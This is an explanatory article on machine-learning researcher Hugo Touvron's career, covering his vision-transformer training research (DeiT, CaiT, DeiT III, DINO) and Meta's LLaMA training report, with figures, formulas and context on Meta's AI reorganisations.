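# Hugo Touvron: career and research, from image recognition to Meta's Llama models

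## Touvron's career in university, publication and press records

Hugo Touvron is a machine-learning researcher best known as the first author of the two 2023 papers that introduced Meta's language models LLaMA and Llama 2. He previously worked on image recognition, and earned a doctorate in it at Sorbonne Université in Paris while working with Meta's research laboratory. Academic citations begin with the first author's surname, so researchers usually cite the models as "Touvron et al."

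The Llama models mattered largely because Meta made them available to outsiders. In May 2025 Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* credited the LLaMA paper with helping to make freely available models a serious alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Because 14 people signed that paper and 68 signed the one on Llama 2, it is hard to tell from a citation who did what. The outline of Touvron's career comes from a university's prize notice, a professor's list of former students, a bibliographic database, title pages and a handful of press reports.

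### Some basic terms

Touvron became known for papers on transformers, neural networks that take their input as a series of tokens and compare each token with the others in a step called attention. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give each of the others, then mixes in information from them in that proportion. It repeats this step in every layer; the smallest LLaMA model has 32 layers and the largest has 80. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model like LLaMA lets each token draw only on earlier ones. In an image, a token is a small square patch, and a transformer that works on patches is called a vision transformer. The two kinds of transformer otherwise work in much the same way, which probably made it easier for Touvron, a specialist in images, to move to language.

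Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Researchers usually count them in billions, so 7B means seven billion. They start out more or less random, so the network's output is useless at first. Training then nudges them over very many examples until the output comes close to what the researchers want.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. In this round, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The two larger LLaMA models were pretrained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later round on narrower data, which can turn a general model into a chat assistant, or a general image network into one that tells bird species apart.

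A model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, also called weights. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it. This is less than full openness, because the licence may still forbid some uses and the developer may keep the training data private.

### From medical images to a Sorbonne doctorate

The earliest papers in DBLP's *Hugo Touvron*, an entry in a public bibliography of computer science, date from 2019. One is a four-page conference paper, written with Sylvain Faisan, Florian Tilquin and Vincent Noblet, on the pitfalls of computer-aided diagnosis systems that learn from several databases at once. A known difficulty in medical imaging is that a program trained on scans from several sources may learn to recognise the source instead of the disease, and then fail on scans from elsewhere. None of the three co-authors appears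 again in Touvron's list. DBLP gives no institution for the paper, so the entry does not show where Touvron was working or studying when he wrote it.

The other 2019 paper, on image recognition, belongs to the next stage of Touvron's career. He wrote it with Andrea Vedaldi, Matthijs Douze and Hervé Jégou, and presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Jégou, who became Touvron's most constant collaborator, was a researcher at FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research), Meta's research laboratory, which has a site in Paris.

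Touvron's doctorate ran from 2019 to 2022, according to the list of former students that the computer-vision researcher Matthieu Cord keeps on a page at ISIR, Sorbonne's institute for intelligent systems and robotics. Some of the older entries name an industrial partner, usually the electronics company Thales. Touvron's entry gives only the years and the subject, with no mention of Facebook or Meta.

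The link to FAIR appears instead in the thesis's supervision. SCAI's *ISIS-GRETSI-EEA 2023 thesis prize* (2023), a notice from Sorbonne's centre for artificial intelligence, lists Cord as the thesis director and Jégou as the supervisor. In a French doctorate, the director is the academic responsible to the university for the thesis, and a second person may also guide the research.

DBLP lists 18 papers by Touvron that first appeared between 2019 and 2022, half of them in 2021. Jégou co-authored 16 of the 18. Cord co-authored nine, all of them with Jégou. Author lists are crude evidence, since people get authorship for many kinds of help, but these numbers fit a doctorate done largely within the FAIR group, with Cord, the university professor, joining on about half of the papers.

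Touvron's thesis is titled *Architectures and Training for Visual Understanding*, and DBLP dates it to 2022. According to SCAI, it examines how a neural network's architecture interacts with its training procedure, especially in transformers for images, where researchers had paid little attention to training procedures. The architecture is the set of computations the network performs and their order. The training procedure covers the choices that determine the parameters' final values, such as how long to train, how much to adjust the parameters at each step, and how to crop or distort the example images.

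When a new architecture is introduced with a new training procedure and scores higher than an old one, either could be the cause, and a researcher has to hold one fixed to find out which. Much of Touvron's work on images deals with this problem. DeiT III, one of the last papers of his doctorate, proposes a new training recipe for vision transformers because researchers were still using procedures made for convolutional networks, the older type of image network. *Cookbook for Vision Transformers*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the paper, lists its authors' affiliations as Meta and Sorbonne University, the two institutions involved in his doctorate.

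In June 2023 the thesis won the ISIS-GRETSI-EEA prize for work on signals, images and vision. GdR ISIS, a research network under the French national research organisation CNRS, awards the prize jointly with two French associations, GRETSI and the Club EEA. GdR ISIS's *Rapport d’activité 2019* (2023) describes it as an annual national prize for particularly original and innovative work, with winners invited to speak at GRETSI's biennial conference. GdR ISIS had 202 laboratories and about 4,600 members in May 2023.

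Its roots are in signal processing. It made machine learning a separate theme only around 2019, because its members had taken up the subject and its industrial partners pressed for it. So the recognition came from a wider research community than that of the machine-learning conferences where Touvron usually published. SCAI announced the prize on 29 June 2023, four months after the LLaMA paper and a few weeks before the Llama 2 paper, but the prize was only for the thesis work on images, which included neither language model.

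### From FAIR to the Llama papers

Touvron's move from images to language looks abrupt in a list of paper titles, but some of the collaborators were the same. Three of Touvron's 13 co-authors on the LLaMA paper, Armand Joulin, Edouard Grave and Gautier Izacard, had already written papers on image models with Touvron in 2021.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists all 14 authors under "Meta AI", a general name for the company's AI work that does not identify a team. Business Insider treats the group as part of FAIR. A footnote on the title page declares equal contribution, so Touvron's position as first author is weak evidence that he did more of the work than the others. The footnote also gives five addresses for correspondence, those of Touvron, Thibaut Lavril, Izacard, Grave and Guillaume Lample. The inclusion of Touvron's address is somewhat better evidence of a central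 role, because corresponding authors are normally people who can answer questions about the whole paper.

In the same month, February 2023, Meta was setting up a separate organisation for generative AI. Varnham O'Regan and Huang, in *The Key People Driving Meta’s Generative AI Work*, report that the excitement over OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught the company unprepared, and that it hurried to form a team that could put the technology into its apps. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, ran the team. By the time of their article, 551 people reported to him through six deputies, while Meta was cutting staff elsewhere.

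This was GenAI, the group that took over the development of the Llama models. The Llama 2 paper names GenAI on its title page and again lists Touvron as first author. Its 68 authors include six of the 14 people who wrote the LLaMA paper: Touvron, Lavril, Naman Goyal, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Xavier Martinet and Aurélien Rodriguez.

Touvron may well have moved from FAIR to GenAI in the first half of 2023, but the title page alone does not prove it. It lists all 68 authors under one heading, including two, Lavril and Lachaux, who by Business Insider's dates had left Meta in June, the month before the paper came out. The heading shows where the project belonged, but it is less reliable evidence of where any one author worked.

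Touvron's later papers also leave the question of the team open. In August 2023 he was one of 25 authors on a paper about Code Llama, a version of the model for writing software. Baptiste Rozière was first author. A 2024 paper, again on images, is about selecting training data automatically. Touvron is seventh of its 13 authors, and Jégou is again among them. Joulin is also listed, a year after leaving Meta, so some of the work was probably old by the time it appeared. The paper is therefore weak evidence that Touvron had returned to the old group.

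The 2024 paper is the most recent item in DBLP's list, last updated on 31 October 2025. The list has 22 papers besides the thesis, and Touvron is first author of 14. Bibliographies miss some publications, especially reports with hundreds of authors, so the lack of a newer entry is not evidence that Touvron had stopped doing research.

### Meta after LLaMA

A Business Insider article from May 2025 gives firmer evidence of Touvron's employment. It found that three of the 14 LLaMA authors were still at Meta: Touvron, a research scientist; Martinet, a research engineer; and Faisal Azhar, a technical program leader. *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* (Johnivan, 2025) gave the same three names on 27 May, but it took the count from Business Insider, so it is not independent evidence.

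Business Insider traced the other eleven through their LinkedIn profiles. Five were at Mistral in Paris: Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped to found the company, and Lachaux, Lavril and Rozière. Of the other six, Joulin was at Google DeepMind, Izacard at Microsoft AI, Grave at the French laboratory Kyutai, Eric Hambro at Anthropic, Rodriguez at Cohere and Goyal at Thinking Machines Lab. The eleven had stayed at Meta for more than five years on average.

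Seven of the 14 had left by the end of June 2023, before Llama 2 came out. They included four of the five people whose addresses appeared on the LLaMA title page, and Touvron was the fifth. He may be the first author on both papers partly because he stayed, though this is a guess.

The count also predates the largest upheaval in Meta's AI work. It is good evidence that Touvron was at the company in May 2025, but not that he stayed. FAIR's leadership was already changing by then. Joelle Pineau, who had led the laboratory for eight years, had announced in April that she would step down, and Robert Fergus, one of its founders, was returning to replace her.

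That same month, Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* described a memo from Chris Cox, the chief product officer, dividing the product side into two parts. An AI products team under Connor Hayes was responsible for the Meta AI assistant and for features inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. AGI Foundations, under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, was responsible for the Llama models and for work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed outside the new structure, except for one multimedia team that moved to AGI Foundations. Business Insider had given Touvron's job title but not his team, so he could have been inside or outside the new structure.

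Within weeks Meta reorganised again. In June it invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling company Scale AI and brought in Scale's chief executive, the 28-year-old Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (Fortune, 2025). Llama 4, the latest version, had fallen short of expectations, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to release language models and products faster. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and for years its best-known researcher, now reported to Wang instead of Cox.

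By November LeCun was leaving Meta, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), which also reported that the company had laid off some of FAIR's senior directors in a cut of 600 AI jobs. In June 2026 Meta appointed the computer scientist Dawn Song to lead its research side as vice-president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

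## The image-recognition experiments, 2019–2024

Touvron's image papers keep returning to the problem behind the thesis, that of telling the effect of a network's design from the effect of its training. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, wrote the problem as a formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = f(A, T, N)$$

Here A is the architecture, T is the training procedure with all its settings, and N is noise, including the luck involved when researchers report the best of many attempts. Before comparing two architectures, researchers would ideally find the best training procedure for each. That takes too much computing, so most papers compare a new network with scores from older papers, whose networks often had weaker training.

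Accuracy in these experiments nearly always means accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual version has about 1.28 million photographs for training and 50,000 for evaluation. A network's score is the share of those 50,000 for which its first guess among 1,000 categories matches the label, so one percentage point is 500 photographs. Percentages below refer to this test unless the text names another.

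### Object sizes in training and testing

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) is the simplest case, because the network's design stayed the same throughout. It started from a mismatch between how standard software prepared photographs for training and for testing. During training, the software cut a random rectangle out of each photograph and resized it to 224 × 224 pixels, which gave the network a slightly different picture on every pass. During testing, it shrank the whole photograph until the shorter side was 256 pixels and kept the central 224 × 224 square.

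Suppose a photograph is 1,000 pixels square and contains a horse 200 pixels wide. If the training rectangle is 500 pixels across and includes the horse, shrinking it to 224 pixels leaves the horse 90 pixels wide. In the test, shrinking the whole photograph to 256 pixels leaves the horse only 51 pixels wide. The training rectangle can cover from about 8% of the photograph to all of it. Averaging over the possibilities, Touvron and colleagues calculated that objects look about 80% as large in testing as in training. This matters because a convolutional network handles changes in an object's position well, but has to learn from examples what the object looks like at each size.

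Using larger test images is the obvious fix, but it helps only up to a point. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 77.0% when trained and tested at 224 pixels. With no further training, it scored 78.4% on test images of 288 pixels, but only 76.6% at 448 pixels. Near its end, the network averages its features over a grid of positions, which grows from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14 when the image doubles in width. Averages over more positions vary less, so the last layers receive values unlike those in training, which lowers the score.

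A short round of fine-tuning on the last layers corrects for this and raised the same network's score by two points, to 79.0% at 384 pixels. The network also beat a ResNet-50 trained at 384 pixels from the start, and took 151.5 hours of computing on one graphics processor (GPU) instead of 348.5. The largest network in the paper, which other researchers had pretrained on 940 million public images, rose from 85.4% to 86.4%, the highest single-crop score then published. These gains came from changing the image size, and were as large as those that supported papers on new architectures.

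### DeiT and the need for private data

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. It performed very well when trained on 300 million labelled images that Google kept private, but poorly when trained on ImageNet alone. They concluded that transformers "do not generalize well when trained on insufficient amounts of data". If this limitation were inherent to the design, few laboratories outside the largest companies could have used the model.

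In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), Touvron, Cord and colleagues tested whether the problem lay in how the model was trained. Their DeiT-B (data-efficient image transformer) has the same design as Google's ViT-B, with 86 million parameters, and was trained only on ImageNet. ViT-B had scored 77.9% when trained on ImageNet alone, with 384-pixel images. DeiT-B scored 81.8% at 224 pixels and 83.1% after fine-tuning at 384. Part of the gain came from earlier work by Ross Wightman, an independent researcher who wrote the image-model library timm. His training recipe had brought ViT-B to 79.35%, and the DeiT team built on it.

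The recipe mostly consists of ways to get more training from each photograph. Mixup blends two photographs, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another, with the label divided accordingly. Repeated augmentation puts several distorted copies of the same photograph into one training step. When Touvron and colleagues removed Mixup and CutMix together, accuracy at 224 pixels fell from 81.8% to 75.8%. Removing only repeated augmentation lowered accuracy to 76.5%, and switching to an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) lowered it to 74.5%. They did not retune the other settings after each change, so these drops probably overstate what each ingredient contributes on its own.

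The paper's other contribution was a form of distillation, in which a network called the student learns to imitate another called the teacher. The teacher was a convolutional network that scored 82.9%. For every training image it picked one category, and the student had to match both that choice and the true label:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{CE}(p, y_t)$$

In this formula, p is the student's set of probabilities for the 1,000 categories, y is the true label, and y_t is the category the teacher scores highest. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label, so it is large when that probability is low. The teacher's choice can be more useful than the true label. If a photograph shows a landscape with a small cat in the corner, a random crop may miss the cat. The true label is still "cat", but the teacher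 classifies what is in the crop.

A vision transformer normally has an extra token, called the class token, that gathers information from the patches through attention. The network makes its prediction from this token. DeiT adds a distillation token beside it. Half of the loss compares the class token's prediction with the true label, and the other half compares the distillation token's prediction with the label predicted by the teacher. At test time the network combines the two tokens' predictions.

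At 224 pixels, the usual form of distillation, which copies the teacher's full set of probabilities, did not improve on the 81.8% accuracy reached without distillation. Using only the teacher's top choice raised accuracy to 83.0%, which was most of the gain, and adding the extra token raised it to 83.4%. Touvron and colleagues also tried a second class token trained on the true label. It added nothing, which is good evidence that the extra token helped because of the teacher's information.

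The kind of teacher also affected the student's accuracy. A transformer teacher with 81.8% accuracy produced a student with 81.9%, while a convolutional teacher with 81.7% produced one with 82.7%, probably because the second student picked up some of the assumptions about images built into convolutional networks.

Training DeiT-B took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, plus 20 hours for optional fine-tuning at 384 pixels. The paper's best score, 85.2%, took considerably more computing because it needed a trained teacher and 1,000 passes over the data instead of 300. That score beat the 84.15% of a ViT-B pretrained on Google's private images, but a much larger ViT pretrained on the same images had reached 88.55%. DeiT therefore made a competitive vision transformer possible without a huge dataset, though more data still helped.

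*A Survey on Cell Nuclei Instance Segmentation and Classification* (2024) counts DeiT among the first successful attempts to train vision transformers efficiently. It also cites a study by Steiner and colleagues, who found that carefully distorting the images and using other safeguards against overfitting could generally help as much as training on about ten times the data.

### LayerScale and deeper transformers

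DeiT-B has 12 blocks, each made of an attention step and a small feed-forward network. Adding blocks usually improves a network, but training with DeiT's recipe became unstable beyond 18 blocks. In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) addressed this by adding a small component called LayerScale.

In a transformer, each step computes an update and adds it to its input. LayerScale multiplies the update by a set of learned weights before the addition. For the attention step:

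$$x' = x + \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d)\,\mathrm{SA}(\eta(x))$$

Here x is the list of d numbers that represents a token, η rescales those numbers to a standard range, and SA is the attention step. Each of the d numbers in the update has its own weight λ. The feed-forward step works the same way with its own weights. All the weights start at the same small value, which is 0.1 for networks of up to 18 blocks, 0.00001 for 24 blocks and 0.000001 for deeper ones.

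With weights that small, every block at first passes its input on almost unchanged, so the early updates from dozens of untrained blocks can't add up and overwhelm the signal. As the weights change during training, each block begins to contribute. LayerScale doesn't let the network compute anything new, since folding the weights into the matrix just before them would give the same result. It is formally part of the architecture, but it helps by making training easier, so it is hard to classify as either A or T in the formula.

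To measure the effect, Touvron and colleagues varied the depth of the smaller DeiT-S. With 36 blocks and the original settings, training failed before the end. After they adjusted stochastic depth, a technique that randomly skips blocks during training, the network reached 81.9% accuracy. With LayerScale it reached 82.9%. They then trained a fresh network with the LayerScale weights fixed from the start at their learned values, and it reached only 81.6%. The gradual change in these weights during training apparently helped more than their final values did.

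The full model, CaiT, also has two new final blocks that only gather information from the patches into the class token. In the paper's step-by-step comparison from DeiT-S to a 36-block CaiT, these blocks raised accuracy from 83.0% to 83.2%. Longer training, fine-tuning on larger images, distillation and a different way of cropping test images raised it to 85.4%. The largest CaiT reached 86.5%, matching the best convolutional network trained without outside data while using about a fifth fewer parameters.

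DeiT's distillation token brought no advantage in CaiT. A small CaiT scored 78.5% with the token and 78.4% without it, and a large one scored 84.7% with it and 84.8% without. *Depth-Wise Convolutions in Vision Transformers for Efficient Training on Small Datasets* (2024) reports that small CaiT models trained on small datasets did not need LayerScale once a convolutional module was added.

### Old designs with new recipes

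The DeiT paper had listed its DeiT-S at 79.8% and ResNet-50, a network of roughly the same size, at 76.2%. The ResNet-50 figure came from a training procedure several years older, so the gap was not clear evidence that transformers were better.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman and colleagues updated only the training procedure, keeping the 2015 design and the 224-pixel test images. Published scores for ResNet-50 had ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%, with the common reference version at 76.1%. Their longest recipe, with 600 passes over the data, reached 80.4%. This gain of 4.3 points over the reference version is larger than DeiT-S's apparent lead. A shorter recipe of 100 passes reached 78.1% in 15 hours on four GPUs.

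They then ran a crossed comparison, probably the clearest experiment in this line of work. They tuned one training recipe, A2, for ResNet-50 and another, T2, for DeiT-S, with the same number of passes through the training data, and trained both networks with each recipe. They tested them all on the usual ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images.

| Network | ImageNet, recipe A2 | ImageNet, recipe T2 | ImageNet-V2, recipe A2 | ImageNet-V2, recipe T2 |
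|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% | 68.1% | 69.2% |

On ImageNet, ResNet-50 beats DeiT-S when both are trained with the A2 recipe, but DeiT-S wins when both use T2. Training the two networks identically doesn't settle which is better, because the choice of recipe can decide the winner.

Some of these gaps are more reliable than others. Wightman and colleagues trained 100 copies of ResNet-50 with A2, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the images. The scores ranged from 79.50% to 79.98% and averaged 79.72%. The run in the table was slightly better than average, so luck could account for much of ResNet-50's 0.3-point lead, but hardly for DeiT-S's 1.2-point lead with T2. Overall, DeiT-S is slightly ahead in the table, but by far less than the older figures suggested.

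*DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) updated the training recipe for the plain vision transformer, as the earlier paper had done for ResNet-50. By then researchers had proposed many modified transformers. One of the best known, Swin, restricts attention to local windows, and its Swin-B version had scored 83.5%, compared with 81.8% for DeiT-B. ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, had reached 83.8% at a similar size.

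The new recipe was in some ways simpler than the old one. It applied one of three distortions, chosen at random, to each training image: turning it grey, inverting its bright tones or blurring it. It also used LayerScale and a different loss, and it made the training images smaller than the test images, an idea from the 2019 resolution paper. With this recipe and up to 800 passes through the training data, the unmodified ViT-B reached 83.8%, matching ConvNeXt and passing Swin. The larger ViT-H, trained on ImageNet alone, reached 85.2%, 5.1 points above the previous best for that design with ordinary labelled training at the same resolution.

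Swin's design may still have contributed to its accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues trained Swin-B with the new recipe, its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 82.2%, but they had tuned the recipe for plain transformers and hadn't searched for settings that suited Swin. The benefit of the three distortions also depended on the model, as they beat the older methods on ViT-B but not on ResNet-50. These experiments undermine many claims that a new design was superior, but they can't establish that the old design is just as good, because nobody had put equal effort into tuning both.

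The reliance on ImageNet is a further weakness. Researchers choose settings using the same 50,000 photographs on which they report their scores. ImageNet-V2 is only a partial check because it contains the same kinds of picture. A gain on ImageNet also may not carry over to other tasks. The improved ResNet-50 beat the reference version by 4.3 points on ImageNet, but after fine-tuning on other collections it was barely ahead or level: 92.7% against 92.5% on car models, 98.3% against 98.2% on the small images of CIFAR-10, and 97.9% for both on flowers.

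DeiT III did better on a harder task, labelling every pixel in a scene. The usual measure is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. A ViT-B trained with DeiT III scored 49.3, and Swin-B scored 48.1. Other researchers also used the recipe as a baseline, as Touvron and his colleagues had hoped. *Vision-LSTM* (2024), which proposes an alternative to the transformer, includes a retrained DeiT III model among its baselines.

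### Training without labels

All the recipes so far depend on labelled photographs, but DINO, from 2021, uses no labels during pretraining. Touvron was the second of its seven authors, and the paper gives only Mathilde Caron's address for correspondence, so he should not be credited with leading the work.

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, describe DINO as distillation in which the teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's. The student receives large and small crops of a photograph, the teacher receives only the large ones, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. To do so from a small crop, it has to infer something about the whole picture. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent both networks from producing the same output for every image.

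To score such a network on ImageNet, researchers freeze it and train a single simple layer on top, this time with labels. DINO's best result on this test was 80.1%. The gap between network designs again depended on the training method. With ordinary labelled training, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer scored 79.3% and 79.8%. When Caron and colleagues trained both with DINO and classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set, the scores were 67.5% and 74.5%.

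More surprisingly, DINO's attention maps traced the outlines of objects, although its training data did not mark where any object was. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, gives the overlap between those maps and the true outlines as 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for a vision transformer trained with labels.

Choosing images for training without labels is difficult because photographs from the web show some subjects in huge numbers and others rarely. The 2024 paper on automatic data curation, by Huy Vo and colleagues including Touvron, addresses this with repeated clustering. Ordinary clustering sorts similar images into groups, but common subjects end up with many groups, so drawing equally from every group still favours them. Vo and colleagues repeatedly cluster the groups themselves, then sample evenly from the top level down. *Prototype-Guided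 Diffusion for Digital Pathology* (2025) credits the method with substantial improvements on later tasks. Researchers have since used it outside web photography. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) describes reducing 3.2 million ice-crystal images to 50,000 clusters, then 5,000, 1,000 and finally 200, before drawing a balanced sample.

DINO's approach has lasted better than the labelled ImageNet recipes. Its successor, DINOv2, added a task in which the student network fills in hidden patches, as *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) explains. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up much further and reported beating specialised systems on a broad range of tasks without fine-tuning. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of image models on ultrasound scans, DINOv3 began as a model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.689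 billion Instagram images. Its developers then distilled it into smaller networks, including plain vision transformers and ConvNeXts, so both of the designs that competed in 2022 are still in use.

DINOv3 also addresses a problem that ImageNet accuracy would not have revealed. In long training runs, the network's description of the whole image keeps improving while its descriptions of individual patches get worse, which harms tasks such as outlining objects. The remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the network. *HERO* (2026) applies Gram anchoring to microscope images of tissue. A newer method may already be better. In a matched test on small models, *CODI* (2026) reports an overlap score 1.2 points higher than Gram anchoring when both start from DINOv2, and 2.9 points higher when CODI trains from scratch.

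## The LLaMA training report of February 2023

Like Touvron's image papers, the LLaMA paper gets more out of a fairly standard network through training. A company trains a language model once but runs it every time someone asks a question, and a model with more parameters needs more computing for each answer. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained small models for much longer than usual, which cost more up front but made them cheaper to run.

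### Dividing a budget between parameters and text

Anyone training a language model with a fixed amount of computing has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computing to make the model larger. With ten times the computing, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

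Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer after training more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. They analysed the results in three ways, one of which was to fit this formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the training data grows. The remaining letters are constants estimated from the experiments.

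Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of compute, a larger N means a smaller D. All three analyses found that the loss is lowest when N and D grow roughly in proportion, so a model twice the size needs about twice the text. In practice, this means around 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computing as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

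The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a training budget, but ignores what the model costs to run. Touvron and colleagues followed it for their largest model and went far past it for the small ones:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 |
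| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 |

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the computing used to train LLaMA-7B would have suited a model of about 18 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens. That model should have predicted text somewhat better, but it would have needed nearly three times as much computing to run. Touvron and colleagues report that the 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens, so the extra training did help. They don't estimate how heavily people would have to use a model before the computing saved in running it made up for the extra training.

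The practice has since become common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained to produce small models that need little compute to run.

### The training data

The team used only publicly available data. About 82% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 67% processed by the team and 15% taken from C4, an existing cleaned version. GitHub code, Wikipedia and books each made up 4.5%, scientific papers 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. The team trained on most of this text once, and on the books and Wikipedia about twice.

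Raw web pages are mostly poor training material, so the team removed duplicate lines, non-English pages and text that looked low in quality. It also trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded those that did not resemble the cited ones. It kept code only from projects under three permissive licences.

It was less strict about books. The book data came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are in the public domain, and from Books3. Van der Sar's *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* describes Books3 as a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a private file-sharing site. Authors and publishers have sued Meta over its use of pirated books. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that in June 2025 a judge sided with Meta against thirteen authors, holding that the training was fair use and that they had not shown any harm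 to the market for their books. The dispute over how Meta obtained such books continues. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports an order of 19 October covering two other pirate libraries, LibGen and Anna's Archive.

### Three changes to the transformer

LLaMA differs from the original 2017 transformer in three main ways, each of which Touvron and colleagues credit to earlier work. First, like GPT-3 before it, LLaMA rescales the inputs to each attention or feed-forward step instead of the outputs, which makes training more stable.

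Second, the feed-forward steps use SwiGLU, a function taken from Google's PaLM. The older function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. SwiGLU computes two sets of numbers and multiplies them together, so one controls how much of the other gets through.

The third change concerns word order, which attention alone cannot detect. The original transformer added a code for each token's position to the input. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. The result of comparing two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

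For the DeiT paper, Touvron and his co-authors had removed ingredients one at a time to measure the effect of each. The LLaMA paper has no such experiment, so it doesn't show how much any of the three changes helped. The team mentions that mixing differently processed versions of Common Crawl improved performance in early trials, but gives no figures.

### Three weeks on 2,048 processors

The price of a full run explains why there are so few controlled comparisons. When training the 65B model, each GPU processed about 380 tokens a second, and the team used 2,048 of them:

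$$380 \times 2{,}048 \approx 778{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

$$\frac{1.4 \times 10^{12}}{778{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ million seconds} \approx 21 \text{ days}$$

Repeating the run with one ingredient removed would have taken another three weeks on the same machines. Touvron and colleagues estimate that the whole project took about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four finished models account for 777. The rest presumably went to trials and to runs that failed or had to restart.

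### Scores against GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM

The team compared LLaMA with other models on 20 benchmarks, four of which give a fair picture of the results. These include HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene; WinoGrande, which tests whether it can tell what an ambiguous word refers to; and Natural Questions, which tests whether it can recall facts. All figures are percentages.

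| Benchmark | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-13B | Chinchilla (70B) | PaLM (540B) | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions, 64 examples given | 29.9 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 43.9 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 63.4 |

The result that drew the most attention was that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3, a model 13 times its size. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both had scores, and it could run on a single GPU. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline for its size, because it was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, far too few by the Chinchilla rule. By the 6ND formula, its training also took about four times as much computing as LLaMA-13B's. The comparison shows how badly GPT-3's size and training data were balanced, but not that a small model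 trained for longer is a better choice than one trained by the rule. The paper doesn't test that directly.

The comparison between LLaMA-65B and Chinchilla is fairer, because the two models have nearly the same number of parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. LLaMA-65B scored higher on all five common-sense tests for which both had scores. The paper's text lists BoolQ as an exception, but its table shows LLaMA-65B ahead there too, by 85.3% to 83.7%. These results are good evidence for the paper's other main claim, that public data is enough to build a leading model.

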